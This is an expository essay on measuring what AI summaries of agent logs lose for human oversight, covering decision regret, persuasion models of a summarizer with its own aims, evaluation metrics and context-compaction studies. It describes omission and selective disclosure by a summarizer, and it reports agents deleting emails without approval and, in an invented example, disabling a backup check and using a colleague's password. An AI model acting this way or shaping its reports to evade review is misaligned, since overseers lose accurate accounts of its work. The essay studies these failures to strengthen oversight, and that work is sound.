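Decision regret is the extra expected cost of deciding from the summary instead of the record. With S for the hidden fact, X for the record, Z for the summary and c(a, S) for the cost of taking action a when S is true,

$$\text{Regret}(Z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[c(a,S)\mid Z]\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[c(a,S)\mid X]\Big]$$

Both terms assume that the reader chooses the best action given what they know. Such a reader's regret is never negative, because anyone holding the record could produce the summary from it. A real reader can have negative regret, meaning they decide better from the summary than from the record. Ivry (2026), in *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, splits the measured change in errors into the part due to information destroyed by compression and the part due to a change in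 how well a particular model uses what it receives. A good summary can improve the reader's use of the evidence enough to outweigh the loss of information.

Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, works out what a summary must preserve if regret is the distortion measure. For zero regret, two records may share a summary exactly when the same action is best for both. Walsh presents this as an application of older decision theory rather than a new theorem, and uses it to show why a confidence score may not be enough. In the paper's example, two cases come with 90 percent confidence, but the evidence has a clean origin in one and a fragile origin in the other. Acting is worth 0.50 in the clean case and −0.10 in the fragile one, and verifying first is worth 0.35 in both. If the two cases are equally common, a reader who sees only the score should always verify,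 for an average of 0.35. A reader who also knows the origin would average 0.425, so leaving it out lowers the average by 0.075 per decision.

Walsh's result implies that a summary with zero regret needs at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, when the reviewer has three possible actions: clear a run, investigate it or stop the agent. The summary could be the single word "investigate". This is a problem for oversight because the summarizer would then make the decision and the reviewer would only carry it out. That would be acceptable if the summarizer knew all the costs, made no mistakes and had no reason to prefer one outcome. The argument for longer summaries is that these conditions may not hold.

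### A worked example

Suppose that 1 percent of runs need escalation to an investigator. Missing one of them incurs a loss of 500, and escalating a harmless run incurs a loss of 1, where the unit might be an hour of an investigator's time. An ideal reader of the full record could tell which runs are serious and would incur no loss, so regret equals expected loss. Without a summary, clearing every run gives an average loss of 0.01 × 500 = 5 per run, and escalating every run gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the reviewer should escalate everything.

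Now suppose a summary raises a false flag on 5 percent of harmless runs and misses a share m of the serious ones. If the reviewer escalates only the flagged runs, the expected cost per run is

$$0.01 \times m \times 500 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 5m + 0.0495$$

With a miss rate of 10 percent, this comes to about 0.55, so the summary saves 0.44 per run. Misses account for 0.50 of that total and false flags for 0.05. Cutting the miss rate to 5 percent would be worthwhile even if false flags rose to 20 percent of harmless runs, since the total would fall to 0.45.

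The cost reaches 0.99 at a miss rate of 18.8 percent. Above about 19 percent, the reviewer does best to escalate everything, so the summary has no value. A reviewer who trusts the summary without knowing its miss rate can do worse than with no summary at all. Following one that misses 30 percent of serious runs costs 1.55 per run.

The limit depends heavily on the stakes:

| Cost of a miss | Best policy without a summary | Cost of that policy per run | Miss rate above which the summary is worthless |
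|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clear everything | 0.10 | 50.5% |
| 50 | Clear everything | 0.50 | 90.1% |
| 99 | Either | 0.99 | 95.0% |
| 500 | Escalate everything | 0.99 | 18.8% |
| 5,000 | Escalate everything | 0.99 | 1.9% |
| 50,000 | Escalate everything | 0.99 | 0.19% |

The limit on how much a useful summary can miss is highest when the penalty for a miss is 99, because the reviewer then has no good policy to use without the summary. As the penalty rises above 99, the limit shrinks in proportion. When the penalty is below 99, clearing everything does so little harm that false flags cancel much of the summary's benefit.

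The limit also depends on the share of runs that are serious. If that share rises from 1 percent to 5 percent and the penalty for a miss stays at 500, the limit falls from 18.8 to 3.6 percent. A summarizer that misses 10 percent of serious runs would then no longer be worth using, even though its performance hadn't changed.

A simpler limit applies to elusion, the share of unread runs that are relevant. Escalating an unflagged run is worthwhile if its chance of being serious exceeds 1 in 501, whatever the base rate. Elusion therefore has to stay below 0.2 percent here, and at a 10 percent miss rate it is about 0.11 percent. The filter described earlier left 5 relevant runs among 9,900 unread ones, so by the same reasoning, opening all 9,900 would be worthwhile if a miss were more than 1,979 times as bad as a needless review.

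The analysis so far assumes that the company could escalate every run if it had to. If it has investigators for only one run in ten, the alternative to using the flags is picking runs at random. The flags are better than that as long as they catch more than 5 percent of the serious runs, so the summary is useful at any miss rate below 95 percent. But if the people who bear the consequences insisted on a regret of at most 0.1 per run, the miss rate could be no higher than 1 percent. A useful summary can therefore be far from acceptable, and a company with few investigators should be especially careful not to confuse the two.

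### Comparing summaries without knowing the decision

Calculating regret requires knowing how bad each mistake would be, and people may disagree about that or not know it yet. The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another regardless of how bad each mistake would be. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) takes up a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which source α is more informative than source β if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can attain with α every level of risk attainable with β. Blackwell showed that this holds whenever someone who has α could imitate β by adding noise or throwing information away, which statisticians call garbling. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for sources with finitely many outcomes, and removes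 that restriction.

Garbling can wipe out a summary's value. Suppose another model rewrites the worked example's summaries and randomly drops one flag in ten, so that the miss rate rises from 10 to 19 percent and the false flag rate falls from 5 to 4.5 percent. By Blackwell's theorem, the rewritten summaries are no better for any decision. In the example, following them costs 0.995 per run, slightly more than escalating everything.

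Most pairs of summaries have no such ranking. When the hidden fact has only two values, such as serious or harmless, Blackwell's comparison depends only on the rates of the two kinds of error. Compare the original summary, with 10 percent misses and 5 percent false flags, to a more cautious one with 2 percent misses and 30 percent false flags. Neither is a garbling of the other. If the loss from a miss is 500, the cautious summary is better, with an expected loss of 0.40 per run against 0.55. If the loss from a miss is 100, it is worse, at 0.32 against 0.15. The two summaries break even when the loss from a miss is about 309. An organization that says it has chosen the better summarizer has therefore made an assumption about the stakes, even if it hasn't written it down.

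Blackwell's ordering settles some design questions. A summary with working links to the record is at least as informative as the same summary without them, for every decision anyone might face. But for an ideal reader, the full record is at least as good as any summary of it, so the ordering doesn't help in choosing how much to leave out. A weaker requirement is that the summary fall short of the record by at most some small amount. The statistician Lucien Le Cam developed a theory of this kind of approximation. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) describes it as approximation judged by decision performance.

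### Summarizing for many possible questions

One way to apply such a requirement is to list the questions a reviewer might ask and limit the damage to each. Limiting only the average damage is not enough. If compression adds 40 percentage points of error to 5 percent of the questions and leaves the rest unharmed, the average error rises by 2 points, which a 5-point limit would allow. Ivry, who studies models that answer questions about recordings, instead requires every family of questions to stay within the limit. Across five sets of questions and four models, Ivry found damage to particular families that did not show in overall accuracy. Ivry also proves that dividing the families more finely can never reduce the worst measured damage. For example, a summary might pass for "questions about security" but fail once "questions about passwords" is a separate family.

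Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, avoid listing questions altogether. They ask the user to specify which changes to the data never matter. For photographs, these might be small shifts in brightness or cropping. All versions of an input that differ only in these ways form one class, and M(X) is a label for the class. They measure distortion by the worst increase in prediction loss over every task that ignores the specified changes. The lowest rate that keeps this increase at or below δ bits is

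$$\text{Rate}(\delta) = H[M(X)] - \delta$$

until it reaches zero. Identifying the class is the hardest task in the family, so a message that does this supports all the others.

The savings can be large. Suppose the data are 1,000 fair coin tosses and no future question depends on their order. Storing the tosses takes 1,000 bits, but storing the number of heads takes only about 6. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Dubois and colleagues report files more than 1,000 times smaller than JPEGs, with no decrease in classification performance. Under the theory, once a file holds only what the tasks require, each further bit saved adds a full bit to the loss on the hardest task.

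For an agent's log, however, it is hard to say which changes never matter. A summary that only counts each kind of event treats their order as irrelevant, but deleting a backup after switching off the check on its replacement is more alarming than deleting it before. The fruit fly laboratory had reason to worry about a shift of even one video frame. The guarantee covers any task that the specified changes don't affect, including tasks nobody has thought of, but not tasks that depend on those changes.

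### Harms that nobody listed

A measure fitted to a known list of harms doesn't detect the loss of information about other harms. Improving a summarizer's performance on the list doesn't fix this, and the closer its summaries come to the ideal for the list, the less information they contain about anything else. Suppose a summary has to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each run. Two runs with the same 20 answers may share a summary, and under the shortest possible code they must. If a new kind of harm is statistically independent of all 20 answers, the shortest summary contains no information about it. That summary doesn't help the reviewer make decisions about the new harm, even though the measured regret on the original list is still zero.

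Furutanpey and Bunte likewise argue that when people check compressed images, limiting the error on listed tasks doesn't in general preserve what other inspections need. In their test, a compressor trained only to preserve 30 broad categories exceeded the allowed loss of accuracy on both those categories and the 240 narrower ones within them. Adding the narrow categories to the training kept both within their limits but took about 35 percent more bits. Real compressors discard less than ideal ones, though. With another image collection, a compressor trained on broad categories kept information about narrow ones that a retrained decoder could recover. Unlisted content may survive in an AI summary too, but an overseer couldn't count on it.

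Open-ended instructions, such as "report anything that a careful reviewer would want to know", can help a summarizer catch harms that nobody listed, because a capable model can recognize many kinds of trouble without a definition of each. Such instructions probably help a good deal in practice. But the list of harms then consists of whatever the model treats as important, and nobody can read that list or measure how often the summarizer misses harms that are not on it.

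Access to the record is a more dependable solution, because the reviewer can ask the new question when it comes up. Ivry proves that in the ideal case, compressing after the question is known never takes more information than compressing beforehand, and can take much less. For example, if the reviewer might ask any one of 20 independent yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely for each, a summary written in advance needs 20 bits, while one written after the reviewer has chosen a question needs only one. This works only if the company keeps the record and somebody thinks to ask. If nobody had noticed the strange login after the database job, nobody would have searched the log, however complete it was.

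### A summarizer with aims of its own

So far we have assumed that the summarizer shares the reviewer's goal and fails only by mistake, but their goals may differ. A company may summarize its own conduct for a regulator, or training may have rewarded a model for reports that reviewers find satisfying. A model can also pass on another model's misleading account of its own work. Goldreich and colleagues extend their theory to parties with separate goals, but their guarantee applies only when each party can achieve its goal with the partner it has. Economists have studied conflicting goals in more detail, and their conclusions depend mainly on whether the receiver can check the message.

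Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. To apply its best-known example, suppose the seriousness of a run is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants the level of scrutiny to match the seriousness, the sender wants it to be 0.1 lower, and each loses the square of the distance from their preferred level. In equilibrium, the sender can credibly convey at most whether the seriousness is above or below 0.7. The receiver sets scrutiny at 0.85 if the message is "above" and 0.35 if it is "below". A sender with a run at exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so either message suits them equally. Any finer scale would break down because the sender would gain by understating. If the gap between their preferred levels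 is 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing from the message.

In this example, even a 5,000-token report would convey less than one bit about seriousness, so allowing longer reports doesn't help. Citations might help, but only if the reviewer or somebody else follows them, because a citation that nobody checks is one more unverified claim.

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) analyzed senders who may stay silent but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever they disclose. Suppose a run can pass up to three safety checks, and the sender wants to look good and can prove each pass. A sender with three passes will prove all three. A receiver who knows this will assume that anyone who proves fewer than three doesn't have three, so a sender with two passes gains by proving both. The same reasoning applies to a sender with one pass, so only senders with no passes stay silent, and the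 receiver can infer from their silence that they have none.

This works only if the receiver knows what evidence the sender could have produced. Suppose that 1 percent of backups are unusable, and that a successful test restore leaves a line in the log that the summarizer can cite. If the company tests every backup, a report without that citation means the backup is unusable. If it tests only half of them, a missing citation raises the probability that the backup is unusable from 1 percent to just 2 percent, because most reports without a citation come from good backups that nobody tested. Missing citations can therefore expose omissions only where the reviewer knows which evidence to expect, which is a good argument for a fixed list of items that every report must support with a citation, and for making agents produce that evidence in every run.

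In Bayesian persuasion (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to disclose, and the receiver knows the rule. This arguably fits an AI summarizer better than cheap talk, because the summarizer's weights and instructions fix its behavior before the run starts, and overseers can estimate that behavior from past runs. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) gives the example of a firm that wants investors to approve its projects. Half of the projects are good. Approving a good one earns the investors 1 and approving a bad one loses them 7, so they approve only if the chance that a project is good is at least 7/8. The firm's best rule is to recommend every good project and one in seven of the bad ones. The investors then approve 4/7 of all projects, and their average gain is zero, the same as if they had rejected everything.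 If they could see the quality of each project, they would gain an average of 0.5 per project.

The same thing can happen in the oversight example. A summarizer might flag 80.2 percent of the serious runs and none of the harmless ones. A reviewer who knows these figures does as well by following the summarizer as by escalating every run, since the expected loss is 0.99 per run either way. But fewer than one run in a hundred now reaches an investigator, and all the benefit goes to whoever wanted the runs cleared. Checking citations wouldn't reveal the problem, because every statement in the reports could be true.

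Limiting the length of the message doesn't solve the problem either. Le Treust and Tomala let the firm send only one two-valued message for every two projects. If the firm described half of the projects and ignored the rest, the investors would approve 2/7 of them. It does better by sending one message about each pair. The message is always favorable if both projects are good, never if both are bad, and one time in six if only one is good. The investors then approve 1/3 of all projects. By grouping many projects together, the firm can get the approval rate arbitrarily close to 51.9 percent, compared with 57.1 percent when it can send unlimited messages. The investors' average gain is still zero in each case. Le Treust and Tomala prove that the limit depends on how much mutual information the channel can carry. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) points out that when a sender has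 a single case and few messages, any one of those messages can still be perfectly precise. The paired projects are a reason for overseers to ask for a separate verdict on each run, with its own citations, because a favorable verdict on a batch can cover a bad run as well as good ones.

The reviewer can recover some of the value by committing to a rule too. If the company announces that it will escalate every run unless the miss rate stays below 2 percent, a vendor that wants runs cleared has to meet that standard, and the cost of misses falls to at most 0.1 per run. The threat is hard to keep up case by case, because a reviewer still saves money by using a summarizer with a 10 percent miss rate and would be tempted to accept it. The threat is more credible if someone other than the reviewer sets the tolerance in writing beforehand.

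Such a rule requires an estimate of the miss rate, and the spot checks of unflagged runs that provide it can also discourage omissions. Suppose a vendor gains 1 whenever a reviewer clears a serious run and loses 99 if a spot check exposes it. The vendor then loses on average by hiding serious runs once the chance of exposure exceeds 1 percent. If spot checks identify only half of the serious runs they cover, the company has to check more than 2 percent of unflagged runs. The overseer has to choose which runs to check, because a summarizer that chose them would control the evidence about its own omissions. This calculation assumes that the vendor responds to penalties. Spot checks won't change the behavior of a model with fixed weights unless someone uses the results to retrain or replace it, but they still provide evidence about its miss rate. That evidence accumulates slowly because, at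 the worked example's 10 percent miss rate, only about one unflagged run in 940 is serious.

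## Ways of measuring what a text summary has lost

To estimate a summarizer's miss rate, someone first has to compare individual records with their summaries and identify what is missing. Researchers have mostly done this with news articles, scientific papers and meeting transcripts. They count shared words, ask people for ratings, test which questions can still be answered from the summary, estimate the mutual information between the original and the summary, or check whether someone can do a later task using the summary instead.

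These measures can disagree badly about an agent's log, as three invented summaries of the database job show:

- Summary A: "All 212 tables reached the new database in 14 hours. The agent got past a few minor problems."
- Summary B: "The agent turned off the backup check, never compared row counts and used a colleague's admin password."
- Summary C: "The agent moved all 212 tables, compared the row counts and used a colleague's admin password."

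A is accurate except for the word "minor", but it omits all three events the reviewer needs to know about. B covers all three and nothing else. C mentions the password, omits the backup check and adds a false claim about the row counts, which the agent skipped.

### Shared words

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a method that was long the standard. It compares a machine's summary with "ideal" summaries written by people and counts the words, word sequences and word pairs they share. In the simplest version, the score is the share of the human summary's words that also occur in the machine's.

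Suppose the ideal summary was written by a manager who wanted to know how the weekend went: "The agent moved all 212 tables to the new database in 14 hours, with a few minor problems." Summary A contains 15 of these 18 words and scores 0.83. C contains eight and scores 0.44. B contains only "the" (twice), "agent" and "a", and scores 0.22. If a security officer had written the ideal summary, B would have scored highest, so the score depends heavily on who writes it. The writer also has to read the whole log.

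The method gives some information about general quality. On a collection of human ratings, *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) lists a rank correlation of 0.58 between the method's simplest version and people's judgments of relevance, where 1 would mean that both ranked the summarizers in the same order. But negation barely changes the score. "The agent did compare the row counts" contains seven of the eight words in "The agent did not compare the row counts".

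### Human ratings

Human raters notice when a summary leaves out a "not". Anthropic has used ratings to check its own monitoring summaries. In one widely used set of questions, raters judge, among other things, whether a summary contains the source's main ideas and whether all of its information comes from the source. Raters would probably pass summary A on both questions. They would fail B on the first, because it doesn't mention that the data arrived, and C on the second. B and C would tie with one pass each, although only C's fault would harm the reviewer.

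Completeness is the harder of the two to rate because raters have to agree on what is important. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 experts rated the importance of questions that a summary in their field might answer. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meeting transcripts, but at only 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers.

The same study had 13 models from 2023 and 2024 write summaries of 10 to 200 words and tracked which questions each summary could still answer. Each model prioritized much the same information on repeated runs, with a correlation of 0.98, but the models' priorities correlated with the experts' at only 0.24 on average. For example, physicians gave the statistical results of a clinical trial the top importance rating of 5, while one model's summaries gave them a weight equivalent to 2.5. When asked directly,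 the models gave importance ratings that correlated at just 0.33 with what they put in their summaries, so an overseer can't rely on a summarizer's own account of what it will leave out. Running the same summarizer again probably won't recover much either, because it will tend to omit the same things.

### Questions that the summary can still answer

A more systematic way to measure completeness is to write questions about the source and count how many a reader can answer from the summary alone. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, build on the work of Claypoole and colleagues to turn this into a rate-distortion analysis. If there are N questions and the summary Z helps to answer k of them, the distortion is

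$$D(Z) = N - k$$

The rate is the length in words. The questions come from a model, in four steps:

1. Software cuts the source into chunks of at most 200 words.
2. GPT-5.2 outlines each chunk, with the main point at the top and details below, and states each point in one sentence.
3. Software merges the outlines, and the model writes multiple-choice questions for every point, labeled by level.
4. The summarizer under test writes summaries of increasing length, and GPT-4.1-mini answers the questions from each one.

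Gong and colleagues also define an ideal curve for each level of the outline. They count the words needed to state each point and sort the counts in ascending order, R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ … ≤ R_N. The lowest rate at which a summary can answer k questions is then the sum of the k smallest:

$$R(N-k) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} R_l$$

Within a level, the ideal summarizer keeps the points that take the fewest words. If four points take 4, 5, 6 and 14 words, the ideal 15-word summary covers the first three and has a distortion of 1, even if the 14-word point explains how the agent got into the locked table.

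Gong and colleagues tested the method on passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension collection whose texts average about 5,000 tokens. Larger models generally lost less at a given length. Two smaller models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, did about as well as the larger ones in summaries under 300 words, but gained little from extra length beyond about 500 words. With GPT-4.1-mini, fewer questions could sometimes be answered from a longer summary than from a shorter one. They suggest that inconsistent or invented statements in the longer summaries may have confused the model answering the questions. The distortion score can't confirm this, because it counts a question as lost whether the summary omits the answer or gives a wrong one.

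A 300-word summary shortens such a passage by a factor of about 12. For the database job the factor was 6,000, so the curves provide little evidence about summaries of agent logs.

The bigger problem for oversight is that the questions depend on what the source's author emphasized. Gong and colleagues want a summary to keep the most important information first, and they judge importance by the source's "editorial priority". In their example prompt, they tell the model to skim for a thesis and to split off a separate point only for roughly 80 to 120 words of distinct content, or for a passage with a clearly different role. This is sensible for an article, whose author has usually thought about what readers need. But an agent writes its own transcript. The line in which it turned off the backup check is 13 words long and looks routine, so it would probably get no point in the outline and no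 question. A summary could then omit the line without increasing the measured loss. An agent could even reduce the measured loss from hiding something by writing less about it.

The scores of the three summaries depend on which questions the outline of the log produces. Suppose it produces six: what kind of job it was, where the tables went, how many there were, whether they all arrived, how long it took, and whose password the agent used. Summary A leaves one unanswered, C leaves two and B leaves five. If the outline also leaves out the password, A gets a perfect score and B gets the worst possible score, although B is the only summary that covers all three events.

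This weakness comes from the choice of questions, not the counting. Gong and colleagues note that users can supply their own questions, and they let the relative weight of each level depend on the task.

Even with good questions, a reader who always answers "no" will usually be right about rare events. The overseer should therefore score each question separately on runs where the true answer is "yes", and let the reader answer "the summary doesn't say".

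### Mutual information

Mutual information seems to avoid the choice of questions altogether. Darrin and colleagues prove that it limits the error on any task that someone could do with the full text. Let X be the text, Z the summary, and P_e the probability that the best possible reader of the summary gives a different answer from the one the text supports. Then

$$R_C^{-1}\big(I(X;Z)\big) \;\le\; P_e \;\le\; 1-\kappa\,e^{I(X;Z)}$$

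C is the correct answer. The lower bound is the inverse of C's rate-distortion function, which gives the smallest error achievable with a given amount of information. κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the summaries. More mutual information lowers the upper bound and never raises the lower one.

The bounds are too loose to give a reviewer any assurance. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, half a bit of mutual information implies an error of at least 11 percent, but the lower bound falls to zero at one bit, and any real summary carries more than that. The upper bound is 1 − 2^(−H), where H is the number of bits about the text that the summary leaves unknown. With only 20 bits unknown, the upper bound is 99.9999 percent, while tossing a coin gives an error of 50 percent. Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be loose and rely on experiments to support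 their argument.

One study estimated the mutual information between texts and their summaries by fitting a statistical model to their embeddings. It also ran classifiers on both, for example to detect sentiment or emotion, and recorded how often the labels differed. Across summarizers, mutual information correlated with performance on the four classification tasks at 0.56 to 0.63. BERTScore, an older measure that also uses embeddings, did better on all four, at 0.58 to 0.75. Mutual information was clearly ahead only in predicting how close the embeddings of text and summary were, at 0.81. That result is less impressive because the estimate is itself computed from embeddings.

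Darrin and colleagues' mutual-information measure had a correlation with human ratings of 0.54 for relevance and 0.53 for consistency with the source, slightly lower than the correlations for the simplest word-overlap score. They point out that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they computed their measure on summaries without ratings. They also warn that high mutual information can come from traces in the text that no person could use.

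He, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimate mutual information without embeddings. They study pairs of models in which a small one condenses a document and a larger one answers a question from the result, and they treat the small model as a noisy channel. They take N documents, generate M summaries of each, and calculate

$$\hat I(X;Z)=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\log p(z_{ij}\mid x_i)-\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}p(z_{ij}\mid x_l)\right]$$

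The first term is how likely a model is to write this summary given the document it summarizes, and the second is the average of that likelihood over all N documents. Summarizers of 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense, so a larger model was used to calculate the probabilities for their summaries.

The estimate can't exceed log N. In the main experiments N was 20, so the ceiling was 4.3 bits, just enough to tell which of the 20 documents a summary belongs to. On financial reports, summarizers with 3 billion parameters reached this ceiling. A summary containing only a document's reference number would reach it too. The estimate is therefore useful for detecting very poor summarizers, but it can't show whether a good one has dropped a particular line.

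He and colleagues define the rate as bits of mutual information per token of summary and the distortion as one minus the accuracy of the final answer. They fit curves of the form

$$D(R) = C\,e^{-bR} + D_0$$

where D₀ is the error that remains however high the rate. Each curve for the Llama family rests on three sizes of summarizer, and the formula has three free parameters, so the shape is closer to an assumption than a finding.

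Replacing a Qwen-2.5 summarizer of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion made answers 1.6 times as accurate and summaries 4.6 times as concise, with 5.4 times as much information per token. If these figures describe the same summaries, total information rose by only about 17 percent, and most of the gain per token came from using fewer words. Enlarging the model that read the summaries from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by no more than 12 percent on medical records and 1 percent on financial reports. This fits the data-processing inequality, which implies that a reader working only from a summary cannot recover information about the source that the summary left out. On web pages, mutual information had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds the correct answer.

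Suppose the comparison set for the three invented summaries holds 20 logs of database moves. No other log has 212 tables, but in one other run the agent took the same three shortcuts. Summaries A and C each fit only one log, so they score the full 4.3 bits. B fits two and scores 3.3. The number of tables therefore raises a summary's score more than the three shortcuts combined, and C's false claim does not lower its score.

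### Success on a later task

Coding agents offer a natural test of whether a summary preserves the information needed for a task. When the work grows too long for the model to take in at once, the software has a model summarize it and the agent continues from the summary, a process engineers call compaction.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how early the software began summarizing on three sets of long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether it summarized at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although the lower setting meant many more rounds of summarizing. Judged by task success, the summaries had lost nothing important.

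In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild an existing program, and their instructions included three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions with users, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues explain that agents can recover their progress by rereading their own files, while the rules exist only in the text that the summary replaces. A reviewer often needs those rules to judge the agent's conduct.

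An agent's later behavior is also an unreliable sign of what a summary has lost. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest emails to delete, with the instruction not to act until told to. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Of the 75 that lost it, 28 led to deletions, so checking only the inbox would have missed the other 47 losses. In the remaining two sessions with deletions, the summary had kept the instruction and the agent ignored it.

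Wang and colleagues also provide a correction for good behavior that owes nothing to the summary:

$$ER = \frac{\bar c_{\text{comp}}-\bar c_{\text{full}}}{\bar c_{\text{ub}}-\bar c_{\text{full}}}$$

Here c̄_comp is the rate at which a model complies with an instruction after compaction, c̄_full is the rate with a full history that never contained the instruction, and c̄_ub is the rate when the instruction is repeated right after the summary. If these rates are 60, 50 and 90 percent, repeating the instruction raises compliance by 40 percentage points, while the summary alone raises it by 10. The summary has therefore preserved a quarter of the instruction's effect, and the 60 percent compliance rate, taken by itself, would greatly overstate what was preserved.

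A summary's score on later tasks depends on which tasks someone picks. Suppose one colleague has to switch the company's programs to the new database and needs to know that every table arrived, while another has to explain a strange login. Summary A is enough for only the first task, B for only the second, and C for both. C's false claim about the row counts doesn't affect either task.

### The three summaries compared

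The last two rows of the table use questions an overseer might set: did the agent turn off any check, did it skip verifying the copied data, and did it use a password nobody had given it?

| Measure | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the manager's words (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Human ratings passed, out of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Outline questions left unanswered, out of 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
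| Estimated mutual information, in bits | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Later tasks it is enough for, out of 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Overseer's events missed, out of 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| False additions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Summary A ranks first or ties for first on four of the five general measures, yet it omits everything the overseer asked about. Summary B ranks last or ties for last on all five. These are extreme cases, and a competent summarizer would include both the 212 tables and the backup check. But a team that tunes a summarizer on measures like the first five has no reason to expect improvement on the last two.

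C might score as well as B on decision regret, because the password alone is reason enough to investigate. But an investigator who relied on C would start out believing that somebody had compared the row counts.

### What a measure for oversight needs

The overseer should set the questions, preferably before the run and without consulting the agent's account of it, and test the summarizer on logs for which the answers are already known. Some questions should be withheld from developers so that they can't tune the summarizer to the whole list. Questions drawn from an outline of the log are still useful as a second test, because they may reveal lost content that the overseer didn't think to ask about.

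A summarizer that is given the question may still miss the answer. In one failure that He and colleagues describe, the summarizer was asked which heart procedure a patient had in May 1995, but its summary covered treatment for urinary infections in 2020. The record listed the procedure as background, under "Other Diagnoses". A summary could omit a serious event in the same way if an agent logged it as a routine step.

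The weights should reflect consequences, much as clinicians grade omissions by the harm they could do. An overseer might give the disabled backup check a weight of 10, the password 6 and the skipped comparison 4. A summary that mentions only the backup check then loses 10, and one that mentions only the skipped comparison loses 16, although both omit two of the three events.

A simpler way to weight by consequence is to count only the items that matter most. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) does this with safety rules. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to keep these rules while summarizing, 53 percent survived the first round and 10 percent survived the fifth.

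Misses and false additions need separate counts because they have different remedies and can move in opposite directions. A summarizer that writes more may omit less and invent more, which is one possible explanation for the rising curve that Gong and colleagues found. Both kinds of error are common. Of the summarizer errors that He and colleagues classified, 36 percent were wrong answers, 33 percent were summaries with no answer at all, and 30 percent lacked necessary details. For each question, the scorer should therefore record whether the summary gives the right answer, no answer or a wrong one. A reviewer who finds no answer about the row counts can still check the log, but one who reads a false claim that the agent compared them has no reason to check.

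## Experiments in which AI models read the summaries

In most experiments, another model reads the summary before researchers count the summary's right, missing and wrong answers. Models are cheap to use. One of the experiments below made about 27,000 model calls for around six dollars. Researchers can also control what a model sees alongside a summary and repeat the test thousands of times.

### Teaching a weaker model through a short summary

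In July 2026, a group of researchers tested how much a strong model could convey to a weaker one in a short summary. They had a specific problem in mind. If AI agents had produced 10,000 pieces of safety research, how could a person use it all to decide whether the next agent was safe to deploy? The researchers replaced the research with 48 invented languages, so that they would know exactly which rules a good summary should contain. Each language had base rules that apply to most phrases, such as word order, and exceptions that apply to few, such as a prefix used only when the object is an animal. The test had three steps:

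1. A strong model (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5) received a glossary and 100 short phrases with their English translations.
2. It wrote a summary of the grammar within a token limit.
3. A weaker model (Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B) received the glossary and the summary. It then either translated 40 new phrases or judged whether translations of them were correct.

Gemma translated 43 percent of the phrases correctly with Opus's best summary, which had a limit of 150 tokens. It got 40 percent right with all 100 examples instead of the summary, and 50 percent with both. It did no better with a summary of the wrong language, or with one it wrote itself, than with the glossary alone.

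A model could do the task well and still summarize it poorly. Given the 100 examples, Sonnet translated 93 percent of the phrases correctly and Opus 99 percent. But Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples, while Opus's helped as much as all 100. In one language with object-subject-verb order, Opus stated every rule correctly, while Sonnet put the verb second and misread both exceptions. Sonnet may have translated new phrases by matching them to similar examples, which doesn't require working out a rule that it could pass on. An overseer should therefore test a model's reports separately from its skill at investigating.

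When the researchers tightened the token limit, the models at first kept the same rules and used fewer words. Below 150 tokens, every model started to drop rules. The researchers scored the rules each model kept by how much of the language they covered, compared with the best possible selection of the same number of rules, and Opus scored highest. By this standard, an ideal summarizer drops the rarest rule first. That makes sense for translation but would be dangerous in oversight, where the rare item may be a disabled backup check.

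Leaving out an exception that affects one phrase in 40 would lower average accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The less capable summarizers also stated fewer rules when they had plenty of room, and the gap was widest for the exceptions.

The researchers note that a summary may fail to convey important but rare findings. They did not find that leaving out rare rules made summaries more useful. Opus's summary helped Gemma more than the complete rulebook did, so the researchers tested whether the omissions were the reason by cutting the rulebook down to the rules that Opus had stated. Opus's summary still helped more, so its advantage came from the wording. They warn that in other settings the most useful summary might leave out rare rules because those rules confuse the reader.

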